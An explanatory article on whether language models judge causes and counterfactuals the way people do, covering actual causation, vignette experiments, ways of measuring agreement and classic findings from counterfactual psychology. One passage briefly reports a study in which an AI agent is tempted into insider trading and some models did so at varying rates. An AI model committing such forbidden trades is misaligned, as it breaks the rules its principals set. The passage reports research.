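# Do language models judge causes and counterfactuals the way people do?

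## Causes, counterfactuals and how experiments ask about them

People make causal judgments every day when they decide what brought an event about. In counterfactual thinking, which is closely related, they imagine how the event would have gone if something earlier had been different. Psychologists study both by asking people questions about short written stories, and computer scientists have since put many of the same stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The following example comes from *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares people and models on stories from published experiments.

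A horse on a merry-go-round can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it. The rules forbid Billy to get on, but he climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. Did Billy cause the horse to break?

People tend to answer yes. But the horse broke only because both children were on it. If Suzy had been standing on the platform, the horse would have held Billy alone. So people who name Billy are relying on more than the mechanics of the horse.

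### Actual causes and the but-for test

The question about Billy concerns one horse on one occasion, while the question of whether overloading breaks fairground rides concerns a general causal law. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, draws the same distinction between the general statement that smoking causes lung cancer and the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year. The second is a claim about an actual cause, an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Terms for the two kinds of causality vary across fields. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, use "type" and "token" causality, and Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, use "non-contextual" and "contextual"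 causality. General laws help in judging particular cases but don't settle them, because a smoker's cancer can have another cause.

To identify causes in particular cases, lawyers use the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748 and describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in injury cases. In the merry-go-round example, the horse would have held without either Billy or Suzy, so the test clearly counts both children as causes, which does not help explain what people say.

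The horse example has a conjunctive structure, because the outcome needs all of the contributing events together. In a disjunctive structure, any one of them is enough, and the but-for test fails. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test neither was a cause, even though nothing else started it.

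Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let M be the same for the match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns and 0 if not. In the disjunctive case, where either one is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M), the larger of the two values. If L and M are both 1, setting L to 0 leaves F at 1. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, F = min(L, M), and setting either L or M to 0 changes F to 0.

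Equations like these make up a structural causal model. The model has a variable for each relevant event and a rule that determines each variable's value from the others, so one can set a variable by hand and compute what follows. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* uses such models to apply the but-for test under a contingency. If the match had not been dropped, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause, and the match does too by the same reasoning.

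There must be limits on which contingencies one may suppose, or almost anything would count as a cause. Researchers still dispute the exact limits. Halpern's 2015 revision lets one hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Since the match did drop, the lightning is then only part of a cause, and the full cause is the lightning and the match together. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several further revisions, the latest from 2025. In all the Halpern–Pearl versions, the answer depends on the model, so someone who leaves lightning out of the model cannot find that it caused the fire.

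### Picking one cause out of several

The but-for test's second weakness, which matters more for Billy, is that it counts too many things as causes. Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, repeats an example from the psychologist Barbara Spellman. A motorist speeds for a while, slows down, and some minutes later hits a child who is crossing the street. If the motorist had never sped, the child would have crossed safely before the car arrived. The earlier speeding passes the test, but people don't see it as a true cause of the accident. Oxygen also passes, because no forest burns without it, but lawyers would ordinarily call the lightning the cause and oxygen a condition of the fire.

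People therefore single out one of several contributing events as "the" cause. This is called causal selection, and norms are among the things that guide it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that the word "normal" has two senses. A statistical norm is what usually happens, such as David coming home around six or the lights coming on when someone flips the switch. A prescriptive norm is what a rule, duty or moral standard says should happen. Halpern and Hitchcock include laws and company policies here, along with nonmoral standards such as how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work.

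Billy broke a prescriptive norm, but we aren't told whether children often climb onto occupied horses, so we don't know whether he also broke a statistical one. The two kinds of norm can conflict. On a road where most drivers speed, a driver who keeps to the limit follows the prescriptive norm but breaks the statistical one. People still easily confuse the two. Halpern and Hitchcock recall that schools once forced left-handed pupils to write with the right hand, as though everyone ought to do what most people do. Theorists disagree about why breaking a rule should make someone seem more like a cause.

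### Three questions that sound alike

In everyday talk, people do not clearly separate causes from counterfactuals. Tutorial slides from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, give the example of someone who arrives late and explains that she missed the bus. Saying that she would have been on time had she not missed it seems to make the same point. In experiments, though, it is useful to distinguish three questions about any mishap.

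If Billy had stayed off, the horse would have held, and the same is true of Suzy. A counterfactual question like this is about how the world works, and it has a right answer once the story has fixed the facts.

*Which event would you change so that the horse survives?* This question has many correct answers. Billy could have stayed off, Suzy could have got down, the owner could have bought a stronger horse, or rain could have sent everyone home. The question measures mutability, which is how readily people imagine an event happening differently. A person's choice shows which alternative came to mind first.

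People who agree on every fact and every counterfactual can still disagree about which event was the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this. They hold that causal structure is objective in the sense that, once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is a correct set of equations linking them. Naming an actual cause is a more specialised judgement, made after the event and often with responsibility in mind, and they see no harm in norms influencing it. They draw this distinction to answer the objection that causation, if it is a feature of the world, should not depend on local rules or on the values of the person judging.

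A story that Mandel describes from his own earlier work suggests that asking what caused an outcome is different from asking what change would have undone it. Someone poisons a man who has led a life of organised crime, but he dies in an unrelated car crash before the poison can kill him. Participants saw the crash as the main cause of death. When asked to undo the death, they most often imagined that he had not been in organised crime, even though they did not consider his criminal life a good explanation of how he died. His criminal life passes the but-for test, since without it he would have avoided both the poison and the crash. The crash fails the test because the poison would have killed him anyway, a pattern that philosophers call preemption. In *When Possibility Informs Reality*, Mandel and Spellman say that people thinking counterfactually focus on ways to prevent a bad or uncommon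 outcome, while people thinking causally focus on things that vary together with it.

Results on one of these questions don't answer the other two, whether the subjects are language models or people. For example, a model could correctly work out what would have happened without Billy and still disagree with most people about who broke the horse.

### How a vignette experiment works

These experiments use vignettes, short stories that researchers usually write in several versions differing in one detail. To test whether people pick Billy as the cause because he broke the rule, researchers need a second version in which the rules allow Billy on and everything else stays the same. Comparing Billy with Suzy in the original story isn't enough, because the two children also differ in other ways. Billy came second, and he did something while Suzy just sat there.

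Researchers then randomly assign each participant one version to read. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the changed detail. The size of that difference is called the factor effect. In a made-up example, if 20 of 25 people say that Billy caused the break when the rules forbid him to climb on, and 12 of 25 say so when the rules allow it, the factor effect is 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. Researchers can also vary two details at once, such as the rule and the strength of the horse, which gives four versions. They can then check whether the rule matters as much when either child alone would have been enough to break the horse.

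The same logic applies when experimenters keep the story fixed and change the instructions. In one of Mandel's experiments, 160 students in Canada read about a Mr. Jones, whose car another driver rams at an intersection. Mandel randomly assigned them to four groups and asked each group to focus on a different kind of thought about Jones, such as something he did that led him into the accident or something he could have done to avoid it. The students then rated how much they agreed that "Mr. Jones caused the accident", on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They rated separate statements about whether he could have prevented it, was to blame and had control. Mandel also varied the order of the cause and prevention statements between participants, so that an effect of order would not be mistaken for an effect of the instructions.

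Nie and colleagues asked yes/no questions and collected 25 answers to each story from people they recruited online. For some stories, this meant rewriting the original question. One experiment had asked to what extent one event caused another, from "not at all" to "totally"; the new version asked only whether it did. The change loses information about degree, because a person who is barely persuaded and one who is certain both answer yes, although the share of yes answers across 25 people recovers some of it. A yes/no question about Billy is also a weak test of causal selection, because a participant who says yes to Billy could also say yes to Suzy if asked. To see whether people single Billy out, a researcher has to ask about both children or make participants choose between them.

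### Putting a language model through the same experiment

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. In a vignette study, the prompt consists of the story, the question and usually an instruction to answer yes or no.

If the researchers have access to the probabilities, they can read off the model's leaning without waiting for it to write anything. They take the probability of "Yes" as the next word and the probability of "No", and rescale the two so that they add up to one:

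P(yes) = p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No"))

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, then "Yes" has 0.75 of the two answers' combined probability. Researchers can compare this with the share of people who said yes, as Nie and colleagues do, but a share of 0.75 means that a quarter of the participants did not say yes, while the model's 0.75 is how one system divides probability between two words.

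Companies do not always release these probabilities, and Nie and colleagues could not get them for the chat models they tested, so they asked those models for written answers. On a few stories, they first asked ten times at a high "temperature", a setting that makes the choice of words more random. The answer never changed, so after that they took one answer per story and gave it a probability of 1. They also explicitly allowed the chat models to answer "not sure", which they scored as 0.5. Their human participants did not have this option. They therefore warn against comparing the chat models' scores with those of models whose probabilities they could read.

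Researchers must choose the wording around the story too. Because people differ in their judgments, Nie and colleagues also ran versions of the prompt that began with a line about an imaginary person, such as a liberal activist or a retired union worker, and averaged the results over 25 of them. In studies that use ratings, researchers can ask a model for a number on the same scale that people used.

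A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can request this in the prompt, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, and developers now train some systems, known as reasoning models, to do it at length by default. The answer then depends on the reasoning text, so the probability of "Yes" straight after the question no longer captures the model's judgment, and researchers score the final answer instead. Zhang and colleagues specify the reasoning steps themselves. In their method, the model lists the events in the story and records whether each one happened, in what order, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. A fixed procedure then works out the yes or no from those entries. Because the designers built findings from psychology into this procedure, an answer that agrees with people's is weaker evidence about the model's own tendencies.

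Developers train most chatbots further on human preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual form, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with that program. The people comparing answers mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, accurate or harmless, and few will have considered the kind of causal question used in these experiments. The training may still change how a model treats rule-breaking and blame, and it could move the model's causal judgments closer to those of ordinary participants or further away. Nie and colleagues included models with and without this training.

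## What it means to judge the way people do

Researchers can use several standards to decide whether a model's judgments match people's, and a model can meet one standard but fail a stricter one. The weakest is that the model's verdict agrees with the majority's on each story. A stricter standard is that the answers have the same spread, so that a story that divides people 60 to 40 also divides the model's answers 60 to 40. A third is that each feature of a story, such as a broken rule, affects the model's answers as strongly as it affects people's. The most demanding is that the same underlying rule produces both sets of answers.

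### The majority verdict and the human ceiling

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult test questions for language models, includes causal stories that the model is told to answer as most people would, or with "Ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. The model is therefore predicting other people's answers, and it could score well even if its own verdict were different. Nie and colleagues ask the model for its own verdict and score it against the majority's. They call a story ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes, as they did for 46 of the 144 causal stories.

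A score of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing how an average person would do. Suppose the shares of people who say yes to five stories are 95%, 80%, 60%, 55% and 20%. The majority says yes to the first four and no to the last. A randomly chosen person then matches the majority with a probability of 95%, 80%, 60%, 55% and 80%, which averages 74%. This is the human ceiling. If p_k is the share of yes answers to story k and there are K stories:

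human ceiling = (1/K) × Σ max(p_k, 1 − p_k)

On these stories, a model that scores 70% is only four points behind a typical person. A model can also score higher than a typical person, because one that always gives the majority answer scores 100%. Predicting the majority answer better than one person does isn't evidence that the model understands causes better.

The majority answer is uncertain when a story divides people. If 55% of a population would say yes, a majority of a random sample of 25 people will still say no about three times in ten.

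Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) give a real example of the same arithmetic in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They asked 1,052 US adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The most common answer to each question matched individual participants' answers 59.3% of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. The 79.5% is the fairer benchmark for a model that tries to imitate particular individuals, and the 59.3% is fairer for a model scored against the most common answer.

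### The same spread of answers

On the five stories above, a model that always gives the majority answer misses the share of yes answers by 5, 20, 40, 45 and 20 percentage points, an average of 26. It agrees with the majority every time, but its answers don't show that people split almost evenly on the fourth story.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judgments of 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model was asked about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, and the study compared the shares of human and model answers that found the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the GPT models' shares differed from the human ones by about 34 percentage points on average. On these dilemmas, even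 the best models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar contrast between clear and contested cases.

### The same sensitivity to each feature

To measure sensitivity, Nie and colleagues use the factor effect, known in statistics as the average marginal component effect. Let Y be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, or the probability of yes if a model provides one. Let T_j be 1 for stories that have feature j and 0 for stories that don't. The effect of feature j is then

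Δ(j) = (average of Y where T_j = 1) − (average of Y where T_j = 0)

A made-up example has four stories. In two of them the event in question is abnormal, and 90% of people say yes to one and 80% to the other. In the other two the event is normal, and 60% and 70% say yes. The averages are 85% and 65%, so abnormality raises the share of yes answers by 20 percentage points. The table compares people with two imaginary models.

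| | People | Model that always says yes | Model that says yes 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal stories | 90%, 80% | 100%, 100% | 75%, 75% |
| Normal stories | 60%, 70% | 100%, 100% | 75%, 75% |
| Majority verdict | yes on all four | yes on all four | yes on all four |
| Average distance from people's share | – | 25 points | 10 points |
| Effect of abnormality | 20 points | 0 | 0 |

Both models agree with every majority verdict, and neither model's answers depend on abnormality. The 75% model also comes fairly close to the split in human answers on each story. If it matched the human shares exactly on every story, its factor effects on those stories would match too, because they are calculated from the shares. But real matches are approximate, and the remaining errors can correlate with the feature the experiment tests.

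In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), people and five models read about a physician who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Like people, every model gave the physician a better character rating for reporting. But people did not think that reporting showed a stronger wish to help others (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), while the models' ratings of that wish rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. Llama-3.1-8B's average character ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four versions, yet it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08. A correlation over only four averages can easily stay high when a model misses a difference between two of them.

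The factor effect can also be confounded by other features of the stories. Nie and colleagues pooled stories from 20 papers on causal judgment. If abnormal events appeared more often in conjunctive stories, part of the apparent effect of abnormality would be due to the causal structure. They acknowledge that their selection of stories could bias the estimates in this way.

An average can also hide an interaction, where one feature changes the effect of another. An effect of 40 points in conjunctive stories and none in disjunctive ones averages 20, the same as an effect of 20 in both. Models seem to reproduce interactions less reliably than main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. GPT-4's effects were also often larger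 than people's, so a model can get the direction of an effect right without being as sensitive to the feature as people are.

### The same underlying rule

Suppose people say yes more often when the person they are asked about broke a rule, and a model says yes more often when anyone in the story did. If experimenters ask only about the rule-breaker, rule-breaking can have the same effect on people's answers and the model's. The effects differ when experimenters ask about someone who broke no rule, such as Suzy in the merry-go-round story.

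Researchers compare rules using cognitive models, which are formulas that predict an answer from the facts of a story. Most have free parameters, which are numbers the theory does not specify. One example is a causal Bayes net, a structural causal model with probabilities attached. When an effect has two possible causes, the net's parameters include how common each cause is and how strongly each one brings about the effect.

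Researchers fit a formula's parameters to people's answers and, separately, to the language model's answers. If one formula fits both sets well with similar parameter values, people and the model may share a rule. If a rival formula fits one set better, they probably don't. Researchers also test the fitted formulas on stories left out of the fitting, to guard against a formula flexible enough to fit any set of answers. Some of the stories must be ones for which the rival formulas make different predictions.

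*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) made this kind of comparison with causal Bayes nets. People's answers correlated at about 0.77 with those of the nets fitted to them, and the language models' correlations with their nets ranged from 0.559 to 0.882. The correlations between the language models and people were lower, from 0.372 to 0.631. At least one language model therefore fit the nets more closely than people did, but a close fit to a rational model is different from a resemblance to people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) also finds that small causal Bayes nets describe language models' judgments well, although most of the language models lack people's tendency to treat independent causes as connected.

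Some formulas have no free parameters, so researchers can compare them with both people's and models' answers. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compared seven such formulas in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*. They found that the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but followed a different rule. Even a formula that fits both sets of answers doesn't explain how a brain or a neural network arrives at them.

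### Stories the model may have read before

A model can also match people's answers for reasons that have little to do with causal judgment. Many of the stories in these experiments come from well-known papers that also report how people answered, and a model may have seen both in training. Nie and colleagues put their stories and the human answers online, so models trained since then are more likely to have seen them. Researchers have measured this problem and the ones below mostly on moral questions, and causal judgments may be more or less vulnerable.

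In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 published moral scenarios by altering a few words or even one letter. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to "shame" him, which they changed to "shave" him. On a scale from −4 to +4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. This is consistent with memorisation, but a model that missed small changes in wording would produce the same result, and the models tested are now old.

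*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence from tests of 21 models on four psychological questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions and the scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

The easiest remedy for memorisation is to reword a story without changing its meaning. Russo and colleagues had a model retell each Reddit post in neutral language, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never identified as coming from the forum. But *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that paraphrasing deals only with word-for-word memory, and that detecting looser forms requires new material. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) faced this limit when it reworded a published scenario that tempts an AI agent into insider trading. Some models never broke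 the rule against it in any version. This could mean that they have a stable disposition, or that they recognised the scenario, since every version kept its structure. It is safer to write new stories and collect human answers to them, as Schröder and colleagues did.

### Wording and answer order

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car should spare. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all the preferences of one model, LLaMa2-7B, reversed. They also found that the original experiment had not balanced the options, since choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group only 2,086 times. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore have spared the larger group 75% of the time and seemed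 to favour it. On balanced data, the new labels still changed 53% of LLaMa2-7B's answers and 20% of those of the much larger LLaMa3.1-70B.

To tell how much of this matters, researchers need to know how often a model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) started by measuring this. Given the same post from the Reddit forum again, the four models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as a different trivial detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, with the story unchanged, changed 22.8%. Such changes of format also changed 19.4% of reasoning models' verdicts.

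Newer models may be more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of equivalent scenarios that were worded differently. Each model gave the same verdict on both scenarios in at least nine pairs. But ten pairs is a small test, and surface wording was already the lesser problem for the older models. Another of the five, DeepSeek-V3.1, looks far less consistent in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, where its rate of insider trading varied by as much as 70.7 percentage points between versions of the scenario.

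Researchers can address this by presenting the options in both orders, using several wordings and reporting how often answers change when the same question is repeated. Yes/no questions need similar care, because a model may favour "yes" or "no" whatever the story. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgments also shift with order and wording. A model whose answers never changed would therefore not be humanlike either, so a fair comparison would give people the same variations.

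### One model and many people

A single model often has to stand in for a whole population. Researchers usually add personas to the prompt to vary its answers, but personas don't reliably help. When Nie and colleagues tested them, agreement with people on the causal stories ranged only from 37.2% with the worst persona to 42.7% with the best. On moral stories the range was wider, from 18.5% to 37.1%. Russo and colleagues gave models ages and genders drawn from the forum's users, and these models did slightly worse than the GPT models without personas. Pooling the answers of different models did slightly better than using the best single models, with an average gap of 22 points instead of 25.

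Park and colleagues show that thin personas do little because they contain too little information about the person. In the latest version of their study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted individuals' survey answers with 60.4% accuracy from demographic details, compared with 59.3% from always giving the most common answer. Accuracy rose to 72.8% when the model had a two-hour interview and other survey answers from the same person. The richer information also roughly halved two faults that matter for vignette studies: answers that vary too little and experimental effects that are too large. However, collecting it requires finding and interviewing the people the model is supposed to replace.

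The human samples can also be too narrow. Nie and colleagues recruited only people in the US and UK whose first language was English, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a recent study of causal judgment and blame, used the same restriction. Wu and Dreher had two human samples, one of which rated the physician's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the other. The models' ratings differed by at most 0.07 points between prompts written to match each sample's story and demographics. The samples differed in age, recruitment and how the story was told, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but a model could not have matched both with one set of answers. Researchers can address this by recruiting from several countries and languages and reporting a model's agreement with each group separately.

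## Which events people mentally undo

Any accident could have gone differently in countless ways, but the alternatives people imagine fall into a few groups. Psychologists have studied these patterns since about 1980, mostly by giving students a story with a bad ending and asking how it might have been avoided.

### Exceptions and routines

The best-known of these stories comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981). Mr. Jones is driving home from the office. As he often does, he brakes for an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When the light changes, he starts to cross, and a teenage boy on drugs drives a truck into his car and kills him. In one version, Jones left work at the regular time but took an unusual route for the view. In the other, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores. Students then wrote how Jones's family and friends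 would have completed the thought "If only...".

| What the first answer changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Kahneman and Tversky say that 62 students read the unusual-route version and 61 read the other, so the published counts are slightly too high, but the pattern is still clear. Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 (83%) changed whichever was unusual. This was more common for the route (33 of 35 answers) than for the time (16 of 24). But students who read about the early departure mentioned the amber light and the boy more often than the departure.

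Kahneman and Tversky describe the pattern with a comparison to cross-country skiing. A "downhill" change removes something surprising from the story, an "uphill" change adds something unlikely, and a "horizontal" change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely. People mostly made downhill changes, and nobody made a horizontal one. For example, no student wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, although this is obviously true. This also means that people don't simply remove the least likely part of the story, which was that two vehicles reached the same spot at the same moment.

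The answers also depended on whose relatives the students were answering for. Another version of the story included more about the boy, Tom, who had grabbed the car keys during a quarrel with his father. When students completed the sentence for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, usually by keeping the keys away from him. Only 28% of those who answered for Jones's relatives mentioned Tom. Kahneman and Tversky's name for this pattern is the focus rule, which holds that people change something about the person they are attending to.

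### Norm theory

Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that how surprising an event seems depends largely on the alternatives it brings to mind afterwards, and not only on what people expected. People remember some of these alternatives and make up others on the spot, then judge the event against them. On their theory, an event seems abnormal if different alternatives come readily to mind, and normal if it mainly reminds people of similar events. Their "norm" therefore covers what could, might or should have happened, which is broader than either a statistical or a prescriptive norm.

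The theory has a small formal part. Let v be one value of some feature of the event, such as the shore road as a value of "route home". Each remembered or imagined case i adds an amount a_i(v) to the availability of that value, and cases that come to mind more strongly add more. The normality of v is its availability divided by that of the most available value:

A(v) = Σ a_i(v)

N(v) = A(v) / (largest A for any value)

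In a made-up example, thinking about Jones's drive brings his regular route to mind with a total availability of 8 and the shore road with 2, which gives the regular route a normality of 1 and the shore road 0.25. If someone then remembers more drives along the shore and the shore road's availability rises to 4, its normality rises to 0.5 while the regular route's stays at 1. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if these were the only two routes, one could become more probable only if the other became less so.

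The main claim about mutability is that exceptions tend to bring the normal alternative to mind, but not the reverse. People are therefore more likely to mentally undo an outcome by changing an exceptional event back to normal than by changing a routine event into an exception, a tendency called the exceptionality effect.

Kahneman and Miller add other influences on mutability, though the evidence for them varies in quality. People would sooner change an effect than its cause. In a list of ten weightlifters, the last one broke the pattern that heavier athletes lift more. Of the people who corrected one number, 86% changed the weight he lifted rather than his body weight. People also prefer to imagine something better rather than worse. When asked to change one card so that the losing player would win a card game, most strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one.

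The same theory predicts that a misfortune hurts more when its cause was unusual. Kahneman and Miller described similar car accidents, one involving Mr. Adams on his regular route and the other Mr. White on a route he takes only for a change of scenery. When they asked 92 people who would be more upset, 82% chose Mr. White. In *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018), Kutscher and Feldman replicated three classic experiments of this kind in two preregistered studies with 684 participants. These experiments support the exceptionality effect only indirectly, because they measure how much regret people expect someone to feel and don't show what people would change.

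People may mentally undo unusual events mainly when the outcome was unusual too. Gavanski and Wells (1989) told people about an outstanding student's exam. When the student failed, people concentrated on the unusual events beforehand, such as the mother's sudden illness. They did not show this tendency when the student passed, which was the expected outcome.

People can also reason in the opposite direction, from a counterfactual thought to the event that prompted it. In *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (2022), participants who learned that a character had been thinking about what might have been were more likely to infer that something exceptional had happened to that character. So an explanation phrased as "if only", including one from a language model, can suggest facts that nobody stated.

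### Near misses

Kahneman and Tversky's other famous story is about Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, who share a limousine to the airport and get stuck in traffic. They arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. When asked who was more upset, 96% of students said Tees. Kahneman and Miller give the same percentage for a sample of 138.

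Both men missed their flights, and both had expected to. Kahneman and Tversky attribute the difference to its being easier to imagine saving five minutes than half an hour. Miller and McFarland found that closeness also affects people's sense of justice. In their scenario, a man survives a plane crash in a remote area, then dies of exposure on the way to safety. People recommended more compensation for his family if he died a quarter of a mile from safety than if he died 75 miles away.

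None of these questions directly asks people what they imagine. Roese and Olson (1996) came closer by having participants write down their thoughts about a traveller who missed a plane. Participants wrote more about what might have been when the traveller missed it by five minutes than by an hour. Gilbert and colleagues (2004) raised a more serious doubt, as their work suggests that near misses matter less, or perhaps not at all, to people who experience them. The 96% could then mostly reflect what people believe about regret.

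### Events that someone could control

A man driving home is delayed by stopping for a drink and by a flock of sheep blocking the road. He arrives to find that his wife has just died of a heart attack. When Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo (1991) asked participants how things could have gone differently, they mostly changed the drink rather than the sheep. This tendency to undo controllable events is called the controllability effect. One explanation is that counterfactual thinking prepares people for the next time, when a driver could decide not to stop for a drink but couldn't do much about sheep.

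The drink also differs from the sheep in that some people would say he should have gone straight home. In *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, McCloy and Byrne (2000) separated appropriateness from control by comparing only actions that the character controlled. People mentally undid inappropriate actions more often than appropriate ones, whether the outcome was good or bad and whether it was exceptional or normal. The restriction that Gavanski and Wells found for unusual events therefore does not seem to apply here.

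Control also matters when an accident has both a cause and an enabling condition, such as the spark and the oxygen in a fire. Earlier research suggested that people focus on enabling conditions when they think about prevention. When Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) varied which of the two a person could control, participants more often undid the controllable one, whether it was the cause or the enabling condition.

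However, the controllability effect may depend partly on reading about events. *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Girotto, 2011) reports four studies of someone who chooses the harder of two tasks and fails. Readers of the story imagined the person choosing the easier task. People who watched the attempt, or made it themselves, imagined other ways of solving the hard one. Language models usually get only the written story, so human readers are the fairest comparison for them, but we can't learn much from either group about how people think about their own failures.

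### The later of two events

Miller and Gunasegaram (1990) described a game in which Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and both win £1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses first and gets a head. Cooper then gets a tail, so neither wins. *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been* (Byrne, Culhane and Tasso, 1995) reports that more than 80% of participants found it easier to imagine Cooper tossing a head than Jones tossing a tail. Participants also expected Cooper to feel guiltier than Jones, and Jones to blame Cooper, although neither man could control his coin.

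People tend to undo the latest in a series of independent events, which is called the temporal order effect. *The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been* (Byrne, Segura and colleagues, 2000) used games with coloured cards to rule out the possibility that people just expect "heads" to come before "tails", and the effect remained. People still undid the second player's choice when the story mentioned that player first, so the effect depended on the order in which the players acted.

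Two preregistered replications of the coin-toss experiment succeeded, both in bachelor's theses at NTNU, a Norwegian university. Killingberg (2023) replicated it with 211 participants, and a related experiment with 664. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, also reproduced the results for guilt and blame. In a second replication by Nordbø, which used games that end well, people again mentally changed the later event, but the earlier finding about which player would feel more relief did not replicate.

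The effect is less dependable in everyday stories. In *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, Segura and McCloy (2003) described Maria, who does several things at home, such as ironing and making a phone call, before she leaves and has a car accident. When she did nine things, 26% of participants undid the last one, and at most 10% undid any one of the others. When she did three, 29% undid the last, 19% the first and 17% the second, a difference too small to be reliable. Segura and McCloy conclude that in everyday situations the effect appears only when the series is long. But only 42 people read the three-activity version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

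In their second experiment, eight of the nine activities were chores, and in the ninth Maria read a magazine. Overall, 30% of participants mentally undid reading the magazine, and 9% undid cleaning the fridge, the next most common choice. The share who undid reading the magazine was 40% when it came last, 31% when it came first and 19% when it came in the middle. Recency therefore adds to the effect of doing something for oneself when expected to be working, but on these numbers it is the weaker influence.

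When each event in a series causes the next, people tend to undo the first one, as Wells, Taylor and Turtle found in 1987. Any test of recency therefore has to make clear whether the events are independent.

### How an alternative comes to mind

According to norm theory, people undo events whose alternatives come to mind easily, but the theory doesn't explain why some alternatives come to mind more easily than others. Nothing about a coin makes it easier to imagine Cooper tossing heads than Jones tossing tails. Ruth Byrne and her colleagues explain the difference using mental models, which are simple representations of possibilities that people keep in mind.

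Because working memory is limited, people represent only a few possibilities, and only parts of those. In the coin game, they represent the facts (Jones tossed a head and Cooper a tail) and the ways to win (both heads or both tails). They take the first fact as fixed and look for a way to win that contains it. Two heads fits, so they imagine Cooper tossing a head instead. The first event is hard to change because it is the starting point for the rest.

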